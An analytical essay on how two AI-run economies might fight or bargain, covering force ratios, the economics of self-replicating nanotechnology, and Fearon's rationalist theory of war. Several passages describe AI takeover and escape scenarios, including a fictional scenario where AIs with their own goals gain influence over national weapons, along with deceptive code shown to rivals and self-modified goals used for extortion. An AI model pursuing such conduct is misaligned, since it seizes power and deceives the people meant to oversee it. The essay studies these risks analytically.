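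*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* replies that Russia could have annihilated Ukraine with nuclear weapons but was not trying to. It adds that history may contain few examples of overwhelming weapons because wars against a side that has one end quickly or never start. This selection effect is plausible, but it cannot explain why Russia failed in a war that did start.

A better reply is that AIs might fight for different aims than countries do. A country that wants its enemy's land, factories and people cannot use every weapon it has. The essay suggests that AIs might be more willing to fight to the death if they wanted to eliminate a future competitor instead of seizing its resources. B could then use its technology in more ways, though A could also use its larger output in more ways. If B wanted to capture A's industry, it would face some of the same limits as Russia.

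### Technology also takes resources

Research needs laboratories, computers, energy and materials, and A has three times as much to spend on them. Suppose that per-unit effectiveness is proportional to research spending raised to the power θ. If both sides divide their output between research and machines in the same way, the square law gives A an advantage in fighting strength of

3^θ × 3² = 3^(2 + θ)

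If θ is 0, research spending makes no difference and the advantage is 9 to 1. If θ is 0.5, it is about 16 to 1, and if θ is 1, it is 27 to 1. When technology depends on resources in this way, the larger economy's advantage grows as technology matters more.

B could try to make up the difference by spending a larger share on research. If A spends 60 of its 300 units on research, B can match it by spending 60 of its 100. That leaves B with 40 units for machines and A with 240. B's machines would then have to be more than 36 times as effective as A's, but equal research spending gives both sides equally good machines.

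Research may have diminishing returns. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* cites a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling sharply, which means each advance takes more research than the last. If this continues, A's extra laboratories will help it less, so θ will be low. But B will also find it harder to extend a lead, and A can catch up by making discoveries that B has already shown to be possible.

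Superintelligent researchers might need fewer experiments, but they would still need some. Davidson gives the examples of testing a new solar panel under different conditions and mixing chemicals whose reaction nobody can predict. He suggests that laboratories today might be idle about half the time, and that AIs would work hard to use them more efficiently. Running them continuously would double the number of experiments for both sides, but A would still have three times as many laboratories if both had built them in proportion to their output.

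Nobody knows how much research a decisive weapon would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to work out how soon large numbers of AI workers could develop technologies such as nanotechnology. It names only one public example of such work, Binder's design for solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour. Without more such studies, any value of θ is a guess.

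Even Kokotajlo's argument that a small country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on that country having enough resources. He argued that six months of progress at 100 times the normal speed would equal a 50-year military lead, and gave Israel as an example of a country that might get one. He first imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5 per cent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than 10 times as much. He withdrew this version because the United States would catch up quickly, and instead assumed that it would need six more months.

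Sytsma's model includes a similar connection between resources and technology. In 82 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's even though a technological gap did not widen by itself. Reinvestment was the main cause in 80 of these. Higher income paid for more hardware, which allowed wider use of AI, and experience from that use improved the technology.

But some important technologies are cheap compared with a whole economy. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of American output from 1942 to 1945. A country with a third of that output could have paid for it with less than 1 per cent of its own. If B knows what to build and the project costs 1 unit, B can build it even though A has 300 units.

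A larger economy can still try more approaches at once. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of enriching uranium and on plutonium at the same time because its leaders did not know which would succeed. If each approach has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, B's single attempt succeeds half the time, while at least one of A's three attempts succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. So even when the successful project is cheap, the side that can fund more attempts may be more likely to find it.

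A technological lead can also change the resource ratio. Suppose that B's discoveries let its base double every month while A's doubles every year. B would overtake A in less than eight weeks. Technology would then have decided the war, but by making B the larger economy.

### When technology reaches its limits

A technological lead cannot keep its value forever if physics limits how good weapons can become. Once both sides reach that limit, output again becomes one of the main differences between them.

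The advantage from a lead can shrink long before then, even if the follower stays the same number of years behind. Suppose that effectiveness follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near a physical limit. If E is a side's effectiveness as a percentage of that limit, a constant lead in time keeps E / (100 − E) larger for B than for A by a constant factor, here taken to be 10. The table shows how B's advantage changes as both sides progress.

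| B's effectiveness | A's effectiveness | B's advantage per machine | Winner under the square law | Winner under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9 | B | B |
| 50% | 9% | 5.5 | A | B |
| 90% | 47% | 1.9 | A | A |
| 99% | 91% | 1.1 | A | A |

A has three times as many machines in every row. At first B wins under either law, but by the time its machines reach 90 per cent of the limit, it loses under both, even though its lead in years has not changed. If B is going to rely on better weapons, it has to use them early.

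Real technology may not follow one smooth curve. A new kind of weapon could start another curve with a higher limit, and neither side might know whether a better kind remained to be found. Even once technology reached its final limit, the larger side might still lose. If the best possible weapons let whoever strikes first destroy everything the other side has, A's extra factories would not save it from a surprise attack.

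B might also use a temporary lead to gain resources that it can keep. Forethought considers a country whose technology has raised its share of the world economy to 90 per cent. If the country then reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, its rivals can eventually catch up. But if it first takes control of most of the solar system's energy, it keeps a permanent advantage. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so resources in space could dwarf both sides' original economies.

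It is unclear whether the leader could take more than its existing share. If A and B expanded into space in proportion to their output, A would get 75 per cent of the new resources and the ratio would remain 3 to 1. If B's technology let it claim 90 per cent before A could get there, B would reach maturity with nine times A's resources.

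## Self-replicating nanotechnology and the economics of war

If industrial bases double every year, A has months to notice B's build-up and respond. If they double every fifteen minutes, as Gubrud suggests, a one-hour head start could matter more than A's threefold advantage in output. The fifteen-minute figure comes from work on *molecular manufacturing*, which means building things with machinery that moves reactive molecules into exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants.

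### Machines that build copies of themselves

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea of self-replicating nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device is the assembler, which has a robot arm about a hundred atoms long and follows stored instructions to add molecules to a growing structure. A replicator is an assembler plus the other parts needed to copy the whole system: a reader for the instructions, machinery that prepares fuel and raw materials, and probably a simple computer.

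*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's estimate of how long a replicator would take to copy itself. Its parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but Drexler allows for a billion. At a million atoms a second, one copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, a single replicator would make 36 copies if none of them replicated, but if every copy also made copies, there would be 2³⁶ replicators, or more than 68 billion.

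In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a factory instead of a free-floating replicator. It would make about a kilogram of products an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. Tiny machines would build blocks, larger machines would join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on. Freitas and Merkle report that it would take about ten stages to go from molecules to a finished car if each stage joined a thousand pieces.

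The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* reports that later studies preferred desktop factories to microscopic replicators. This makes little difference to the economics of a war, because the number of factories can also keep doubling if each one can build another. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory intended to copy itself in this way.

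Estimates of how long a self-replicating machine would take to copy itself differ by a factor of about a thousand. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) puts the minimum at roughly 100 seconds. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* gives about 28 hours for a simple design. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, but Forethought argues that organisms that simple may be unable to build the complex machines of a modern economy, so it estimates that the fastest doublings would take days or weeks.

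### Whether anyone can build them

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued that nobody could ever build a self-replicating nanoscale machine. He reasoned that a machine that placed single atoms would need several "fingers" to control each atom and its neighbours. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they moved would stick to them.

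*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines could work. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that handle single atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded. Smalley then objected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction without something like an enzyme. Enzymes can do precise chemistry, he wrote, but the known ones need water, and living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions.

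Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Smalley's second objection is harder to dismiss, because only experiments can show how many reactions would work reliably. Neither objection rules out self-replication itself. Freitas and Merkle point out that the finger problems are about placing molecules, and bacteria already copy themselves in water.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of American nanotechnology research, took neither side. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted". It compared Drexler's calculations with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets, which preceded the first satellite by 54 years. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

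Error rates could greatly affect how fast replicators multiply. Suppose that a replicator has a billion atoms, that one misplaced atom ruins it, and that making a copy takes fifteen minutes. If it makes one mistake per billion atoms, 37 per cent of the copies work, and the population doubles every 33 minutes. If it makes one mistake per 100 million, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and doubling takes more than five months. Real designs would tolerate or correct some mistakes, as cells do, but nobody has measured how many a replicator would make.

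Laboratories can already place individual atoms. The National Research Council describes an Australian project that in 2004 put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The process was slow and very difficult. Designers of biological molecules have gone further, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for creating new kinds of protein. But proteins mostly work in water, where Smalley's doubts about materials still apply. As of 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a molecular factory that copies itself. AI systems might shorten the remaining work, though they would still have to test which reactions succeed.

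### Gubrud's account of the war

*Nanotechnology and International Security* assumes that the technology works and considers two hostile powers of roughly equal strength that both have it. In a build-up, replicators first copy themselves, then make larger production machines, which make the weapons. Gubrud expects each stage after the copying to take minutes to hours, so the whole build-up could take as little as a day. Early systems would be slower, since they might need vats of fluid and specially prepared materials.

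Each missed generation of copying doubles the enemy's relative numbers, and even an advantage of a few to one might let the leader attack successfully. Neither side can therefore safely wait once it suspects that the other has started. Gubrud expects both arms race instability, where getting ahead brings a significant advantage, and crisis instability, where moving first does.

A side in B's position faces the most pressure. If B knows its resources are inferior, it may begin in secret, and once A finds out, B may feel compelled to attack before it loses its lead. Gubrud also describes the reverse case, in which an established power sees a rival catching up quickly and attacks first.

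Growth slows only when the two sides start to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. They would then keep redesigning their forces and try to take more matter from places that neither owns, such as the oceans and space. Their machines would end up mixed together there, each with enemies close by. Submarines could no longer hide in water full of tiny sensors.

Gubrud thinks this crowding would reward whoever struck first. An attacker could order all of its machines to fire at the same instant, while the victim's warnings could travel no faster than light. As the machines multiply, the distance between enemies shrinks, and so does the time a strike takes. If the machines double every fifteen minutes, their numbers grow a thousandfold in two and a half hours, which cuts the typical distance in a fixed volume of sea or space to a tenth. Along land borders, the strike time would also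 become short, but it would not approach zero, because weapons would still have to cross the territory behind the border.

Gubrud describes war as a contest in which each side tries to suppress the other's capabilities first, and he considers "nifty gadgets" irrelevant against an enemy who can simply blow you up. This applies only when both sides are well armed. He accepts that a side with both better technology and greater numbers can win as easily as the coalition did in the 1991 Gulf War.

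Gubrud considers resources less important than a country's position in the technology race, because most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A's advantage in resources would therefore be unimportant if both sides stopped building early. If they keep building until they run out of material, as he expects, the difference in how much each can build does matter.

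### What an hour's head start is worth

Suppose A and B begin with equal stocks of replicators, which double every fifteen minutes. B has enough matter and energy to support 100 units of machines, and A has enough for 300. A side reaches *saturation* when it has used all the matter and energy available to it and stops growing. If each side starts with about a billionth of B's limit, B saturates after 30 doublings, or seven and a half hours.

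B starts an hour before A, which gives it four extra doublings and a lead of 16 to 1.

| Time since B started | A's machines | B's machines | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | starting stock | 16 times starting stock | 1 to 16 |
| 7 hours 30 minutes | 6.25 | 100 | 1 to 16 |
| 8 hours | 25 | 100 | 1 to 4 |
| 8 hours 30 minutes | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours 54 minutes | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 |

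After B saturates, A must survive another hour to draw level and about 24 minutes more to reach its 3 to 1 advantage. Outnumbered 16 to 1, A's machines would have to be 256 times as effective as B's to hold out under the square law, or 16 times under the linear law.

More generally, let h be B's head start, d the doubling time and r the ratio of A's limit to B's. Then

B's lead during growth = 2^(h/d)

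time from B's saturation to A's full advantage = h + d × log₂ r

The resource ratio does not appear in the first formula, so B would still outnumber A by 16 to 1 when B saturated, even if A had 30 times B's resources. The extra resources would matter later, by letting A keep growing for 74 minutes instead of 24 after it caught up with B.

Slightly faster copying can give as large an advantage as an early start. If both sides begin together but B's replicators double every 14 minutes and A's every 15, B saturates after seven hours, having completed 30 doublings. A has completed only 28 by then, so B has four times as many replicators.

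The value of an hour depends almost entirely on the copying time, as the next table shows.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Lead from starting an hour early |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Freitas) | 100 seconds | about 69 billion to 1 |
| *Engines of Creation* (Drexler) | 1,000 seconds | 12 to 1 |
| Gubrud | 15 minutes | 16 to 1 |
| Simple replicator (Hall) | 28 hours | 1.03 to 1 |
| Within the range for the fastest robots (Forethought) | 1 week | 1.004 to 1 |

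With Hall's replicator, B would need a head start of more than four and a half days to lead A 16 to 1, which would probably give A time to notice.

A could also make up for an hour's delay by keeping a starting stock 16 times the size of B's. But A's larger economy gives it little advantage in building that stock, because starting stocks are tiny compared with the final forces. B could build a larger stock too, and the race might then begin long before either side openly started building.

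### Energy, heat and raw materials

Freitas was studying replicators that escape control and consume living matter, but the limits he calculates are also relevant to replicators that an army controls. He assumes that building a kilogram of replicators takes about 100 million joules, based on Drexler's figure for designs not heavily optimized for energy efficiency.

At that rate, a large one-gigawatt power station can power the construction of 10 kilograms of replicators a second. If B has one such station, its replicators can double every fifteen minutes only until they weigh about 13 tonnes in total. After that, B adds 10 kilograms a second, or 864 tonnes a day, however fast each machine could copy itself with unlimited power.

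If A has three power stations and starts an hour late, it catches up with B about an hour and three quarters after B reaches its limit. A day after B reaches its limit, A leads 2.8 to 1. A takes longer to catch up than in the earlier example because B keeps growing after it reaches its limit. But during steady growth, an hour's head start gives B only one extra hour of production, or 36 tonnes, and that amount matters less as the totals rise.

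Both sides could build more power stations, but the doubling time would depend on how fast they could build them. A base that needs a part which takes a year to double cannot double every fifteen minutes, even if its replicators can. Powering each machine with sunlight would avoid this problem but slow the copying. Freitas estimates that replicators about two thousandths of a millimetre across would need between 3 and 15 hours to collect enough sunlight for one copy. An hour's head start would then give a lead of 5 to 26 per cent.

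Better designs might need much less energy. Drexler thought 0.1 million joules per kilogram was possible in theory, which would let B's replicators grow to 13,000 tonnes before the output of one power station limited them. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he notes that plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

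On a planetary scale, waste heat becomes the tighter limit. If replication releases 100 million joules per kilogram, Freitas calculates that replicators growing to a mass comparable to that of all life on Earth would have to spend about four months on the last doubling to keep the average surface temperature from passing 27°C. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. Replicators that doubled every fifteen minutes could therefore form a very large army, but they would have to slow down before they had used all the matter on Earth's surface.

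Some of the elements that replicators need are scarce. The designs Freitas examined contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent and the Earth's crust less. Gathering enough could lengthen the copying time by a factor of 19 to 41, from fifteen minutes to roughly 5 to 10 hours. Designers might choose other elements, and either side could stockpile purified materials beforehand. A's threefold output would help it build a stockpile, but this advantage would last only until the stockpile ran out.

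Distance also limits growth. Replicators in the middle of a large mass need a supply of materials and a way to shed heat. If only those at the edge can copy themselves, the population no longer grows exponentially.

### Radiation and defences

A replicator has so few atoms that a small amount of damage can disable it. Gubrud expects molecular machines to be especially vulnerable to radiation and thinks making them more resistant would substantially reduce their performance. Freitas estimates that a minimal replicator exposed to ordinary sunlight for dozens of generations would need enough shielding to make it about 100 times as heavy. Phoenix includes radiation damage among the main problems in designing a reliable factory.

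A side that has fallen behind might recover by using nuclear weapons, because they do not depend on a lead in replicators. But if B's machines double every fifteen minutes, destroying half of them sets B back by only fifteen minutes. To cancel B's one-hour head start, A would have to destroy 15 of every 16 machines, and B would try to protect them by spreading them out or burying them.

Defenders could also use molecular machines of their own. Freitas gives them three advantages over replicators that are still multiplying: they can prepare in advance, they do not have to copy themselves while fighting, and it usually takes less effort to disable a complicated machine than to build one. To stop a population from growing, the defenders need a total mass of at least

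(time to disable one replicator / copying time) × mass of replicators

If B has 16 times A's mass of machines and copies them every fifteen minutes, A can hold B's numbers steady if each of its defenders can find and disable a replicator of its own size within 56 seconds. But the formula assumes that the replicators do not destroy the defenders. Freitas finds that once the replicators stop copying and attack, only the advantage of preparation remains fully effective. B would presumably defend its replicators while they multiplied, so A should expect less from this formula than Freitas did.

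Some early readers thought Freitas had assumed the defenders would have much better technology. Hal Finney, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), wrote that a system able to inspect every cell on the planet would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that much cruder replicators could have destroyed the world long before anyone built it. Freitas and Merkle still consider defences feasible, but agree that they would require significant effort. Finney's objection is strong for the period just after the first replicators appear. It is weaker if A and B have had equally good technology for some time, because A could have built its defences before B attacked.

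Heat might reveal a secret build-up, but perhaps too late. Suppose that B starts with one gram of replicators. After just under five hours it has about 800 kilograms, which give off about 60 megawatts while they multiply, roughly as much heat as a large factory. An hour later B has 13 tonnes. If A notices only when the heat reaches 60 megawatts and then starts from a gram of its own, B has about 800,000 times as much as A. If A already has 800 kilograms of replicators in store, it has as much as B at that point.

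### What remains of war economics

While both sides grow freely, the ratio of their forces depends on when each started, how much it started with and how fast its machines copy themselves. Once both have grown as far as their resources allow, the ratio depends on those resources, if their technology is equally good. Ordinary war economics therefore applies at the end of the race, and A has to survive until then.

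A's speed of response could matter more than its size. A human government might spend an hour deciding whether a warning was genuine, which would give B its lead of 16 to 1. If A's AI detected the build-up at once and started within a minute, B would lead by only about 5 per cent. A would catch up a minute after B saturated and reach its full 3 to 1 advantage 24 minutes later. Taking people out of the decision could restore the value of A's resources, if A can detect the start reliably and its machines can begin copying immediately. Removing human judgement would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

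Resources can again decide the outcome only if each side keeps its own. The running example assumes this, giving A enough matter and energy for 300 units and B enough for 100. Suppose instead that all the matter and energy, enough for 400 units, lies in the open sea or in space and goes to whoever reaches it first. If B has an hour's head start and both sides expand equally fast, B takes enough for about 376 units and A enough for 24. B still has 16 times as many units as A when growth stops, and A has no unused resources with which to catch up.

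## Whether systems that can forecast the outcome would fight

In every example so far, A and B have gone to war. But two near-optimal planners who foresaw roughly how a war would end could agree to terms that match that outcome and avoid the war's losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave this puzzle its standard form in political science by asking what stops rational opponents from finding a settlement that both prefer to war.

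### The range of possible settlements

Let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the cost of war to each side as a share of the prize. On average, war gives A p − c_A and gives B 1 − p − c_B. If a settlement gives A the share x, both sides prefer it to war when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The contest success function with m = 2 gives A a 90 per cent chance of winning when it has a 3 to 1 advantage. If war costs each side 10 per cent of the prize, fighting is worth 80 per cent of the prize to A and nothing to B. Any split that gives A between 80 and 100 per cent is therefore better than war for both.

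If each side lost only 1 per cent by fighting, the range would shrink to between 89 and 91 per cent. This could be a danger with AI-run bases, which might count only machines and factories as losses, whereas human states also lose people. Fearon shows that the range widens if both sides dislike risk, as most governments presumably do when their survival is at stake, but an AI might be indifferent to it.

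The calculation assumes that A and B can divide the prize. If they can't, they could hold a lottery that gives A a 90 per cent chance of taking everything, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem, meaning that the sides cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement.

### Secret weapons and bluffs

Suppose B has a secret weapon and believes it has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 per cent of the prize to B, while A, which doesn't know about the weapon, still insists on 80. Together they demand 120 per cent of the prize, so no deal is possible. In general, a deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 100 per cent plus the combined cost of war. Here the estimates add up to 140 per cent, which is over the limit of 120.

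Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

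Near-optimal planners should avoid some disagreements about who would win. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would agree on the likely outcome, so wishful thinking and the difficulty of the problem would no longer lead them to different estimates. A rational leader who sees an enemy refuse to back down should also suspect that the enemy is stronger than it looked. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its chances of winning for this reason, and he suggests that faulty reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

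Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such disagreements to be especially common between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. The two might analyse the same data differently, and many people might refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. These reasons apply much less to two near-optimal planners. Goldstein also points out that there is no record of wars between humans and AIs to learn from. A and B would have no record of wars like theirs either, but if they are uncertain in the same way, they can still agree on the odds and settle.

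Secrets remain a problem however well both sides reason. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has the weapon, and A can make one final offer. If A offers slightly more than 40 per cent, B accepts whether it has the weapon or not, and A keeps almost 60. If A demands nearly everything, B gives in without the weapon but fights with it. A's average result is then about

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 per cent

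A does better by demanding nearly everything, even though it knows this carries a 20 per cent risk of war. It would make the generous offer only if it thought the probability of the weapon was above two thirds.

B cannot solve this by telling A about the weapon, because B would make the same claim without one. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A signal that a weak side would not dare to send, such as mobilizing an army, is more convincing, but such signals often work because they create a real risk of war.

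### Proving strength without revealing the secret

AIs might have better ways to prove their strength. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that they could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and send back only the information needed for a deal. B could show its weapon to a sealed copy of A, which would report only that B had an even chance of winning. A's settlement range would then run from 40 to 60 per cent, and both sides would avoid the losses of war.

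If B could prove its strength without revealing how the weapon worked, A would assume that an opponent who offered no proof had no weapon, so an opponent who had one would want to prove it. Clifton notes that this reasoning fails if the proof also exposes a weakness. In that case, B should disclose only after A has committed not to use what it learns. If both sides can make such conditional disclosures and commitments, a peaceful equilibrium always exists.

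That commitment is hard to make credible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the same problem in business, where a firm that reveals an invention during negotiations cannot be sure that the other firm will not exploit it. B would have to trust that the copy could not leak the design, and A would have to trust that B had not tampered with the copy. Even a report that the two sides had equal chances might reveal too much, since A would learn from it that a powerful weapon exists and is worth searching for.

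Arms inspections raise a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who counts B's factories also learns where they are. Automated inspectors that reported only the total could help if both sides trusted them.

Clifton gives other reasons why disclosure might fail. An AI may become able to start a war before it can inspect another AI or build a more transparent successor. Building the successor might also take time and resources that the AI needs to keep up with its rival. Finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of it, and this difficulty could persist however capable A and B became.

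### When both sides know the odds but cannot trust each other

A and B might fight even if neither kept secrets from the other. Fearon gives the example of two gunmen who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

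Suppose that A wins 95 per cent of the wars it starts but only 70 per cent of those B starts. A must receive at least 85 per cent of the prize to have no reason to attack, and B at least 20 per cent. These demands add up to 105 per cent, so no split is safe. If p_f is A's chance when it strikes first and p_s its chance when B does, a stable settlement requires

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

Here the gap is 25 points and the combined cost is 20. The gap could be much larger with replicators that double every fifteen minutes, because an hour's head start would give a lead of 16 to 1.

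Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many human wars. European leaders in 1914 thought attackers had a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of settlements and so make other problems more dangerous. His doubt is less reassuring for A and B, whose weapons might change every few weeks.

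Shifts in power create another problem of trust. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A is growing faster and will soon have three times B's output and a 90 per cent chance of victory. The prize is 100 units, of which 5 arrive before the shift and 95 after it. If B attacks now, it can expect 50 units minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 40. If it waits, A can offer it all of the first 5 units. After the shift, A will never accept less than 80 per cent, so B can get at most 19 of the remaining 95. B therefore gets at most 24 units by waiting and does better to attack, even though both sides agree on every number.

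In Fearon's account, a declining side like B fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it fears a later attack. A would like to promise better terms, but after the shift it would have no reason to keep the promise.

Fast growth could make this problem more urgent. If two bases double every 12 and 20 months, as in the earlier example, their ratio shifts threefold in about four years. Between human economies that double every 30 and 50 years, the same shift takes about 120 years. Goldstein cites research suggesting that rational opponents can adjust their bargain while power shifts gradually, but have more trouble with sudden jumps. He expects AIs to improve much faster than humans. But A and B can both grow fast, and if they grow at the same rate, their ratio doesn't change. Even then, a discovery that only one of them had made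 could change the balance suddenly.

Good forecasting may make preventive war more likely, because near-optimal planners would see a power shift coming earlier and with more confidence than human governments do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war, but today's policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may reduce that risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not abuse such an advantage. It finds that rivals would be hardest to reassure if they were very confident that the advantage was coming and that the United States would use it against them.

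A might prevent the attack by giving B enough factories to keep their two bases equal. B could then count on at least 38 of the later 95 units. With the first 5, it would have at least 43 and no reason to fight. Fearon cites a precedent in which European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. But A would have to keep transferring factories as it grew, and B would have to verify that A wasn't hiding any.

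*War Is in the Error Term* gives reason to doubt that problems of trust are a separate cause of war. If a state cannot be trusted before a war, a partial victory makes it more powerful and no more trustworthy. Wars caused by mistrust should therefore continue until one side physically cannot fight, and rational opponents who foresaw those losses would usually settle. This is a good reason to expect few preventive wars between human states. The argument is weaker for AI-run bases if one can destroy the other quickly and with few losses of its own, because the prospect of a fight to the finish would then deter neither side, and the winner would have nobody left to negotiate with.

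### Agreements written into the AIs

Two programs that can read each other's code can make commitments that people cannot. In a simple game, each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Without access to the other's code, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if each submits a program that keeps the peace when the other side's program is identical and attacks otherwise, both get 3 points. A side that switches to a program that always attacks gets 1, because the other side's program then attacks too.

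Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, which makes this a *program equilibrium*. In experiments with a game of this kind, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues found that more transparency between programs sustained more cooperation (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

Current language models can read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs written by people for a repeated version of the game and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. When models wrote their own programs, those told to deceive included feints but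 did not score much better than their opponents.

The code of an AI that runs an industrial base would be far harder to read, and B could show A a peaceful program while a different one controlled its weapons. Even if A read the right code correctly, it might still misjudge whether B would cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some designs that seem likely to betray each other cooperate, and some that seem likely to cooperate betray each other, even when each can fully see how the other works.

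A and B could also merge. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The successor could run both bases and divide the proceeds 90 to 10, and neither A nor B would be able to break the agreement. The agreement might also last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions based on advanced AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

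The danger would come during the transfer of control, because whoever disarmed first would be exposed. A and B could transfer control in small steps, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. Fearon similarly argues that strategic territory should lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of victory.

An AI might instead change its own goals so that it wanted to keep its promise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a general AI might do this to bargain better if others could at least partly observe its goals. But they expect that changing its goals would also make its threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments could encourage extortion and a race to commit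 first.

Such a race could cause a war that neither side wants. In the original example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 80 and 100 per cent to war. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 95 per cent while B simultaneously binds itself to accept no less than 15. Either demand alone would allow peace, but together they total 110 per cent. Clifton's partial remedy is a commitment with a fallback: if their demands clash, the two sides must bargain again before they fight. This works only if both sides include compatible fallbacks.

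Even after fighting begins, both sides might gain by limiting it. Goldstein argues that people limit wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Humans and AIs might share few such boundaries, since an AI may have no cities or civilians. A and B would be more alike, and could agree in advance to spare certain power plants, for example. But such a limit holds only while each side expects the other to respect it.

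### A settlement that favours the weaker side

In a fictional scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an AI loyal to the United States, Elara-3, reaches a settlement with two others, Agent-4 and Deep-2, which have their own goals and have gained influence over the weapons of several countries. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, and shortly before the crisis they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Yet together they get 75 per cent of space, while Elara-3 gets 25 per cent and keeps the Earth.

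Elara-3 accepts because it wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause, and because it prefers a small certain share to a gamble that might leave it with nothing. In Fearon's model without risk aversion, a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept 25 per cent only if its losses from fighting equalled at least 65 per cent of the prize's value. The division is also less unequal than it looks, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth, which may be worth more to Elara-3 and the people it serves than a larger share of distant space.

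To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut cables between many of the remaining processors. An earlier attempt at an ending without a jointly built enforcer ran into problems.

The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that AIs would settle or that such an enforcer would work. But its logic shows why a settlement need not match the two sides' strength. In the running example, suppose that B would still lose nine wars in ten but could destroy so much that A's losses in a victory would equal half the prize. A would then accept as little as 40 per cent, and B could hope for up to 60 per cent, three times its previous maximum, even though A's threefold advantage in output had not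 changed.

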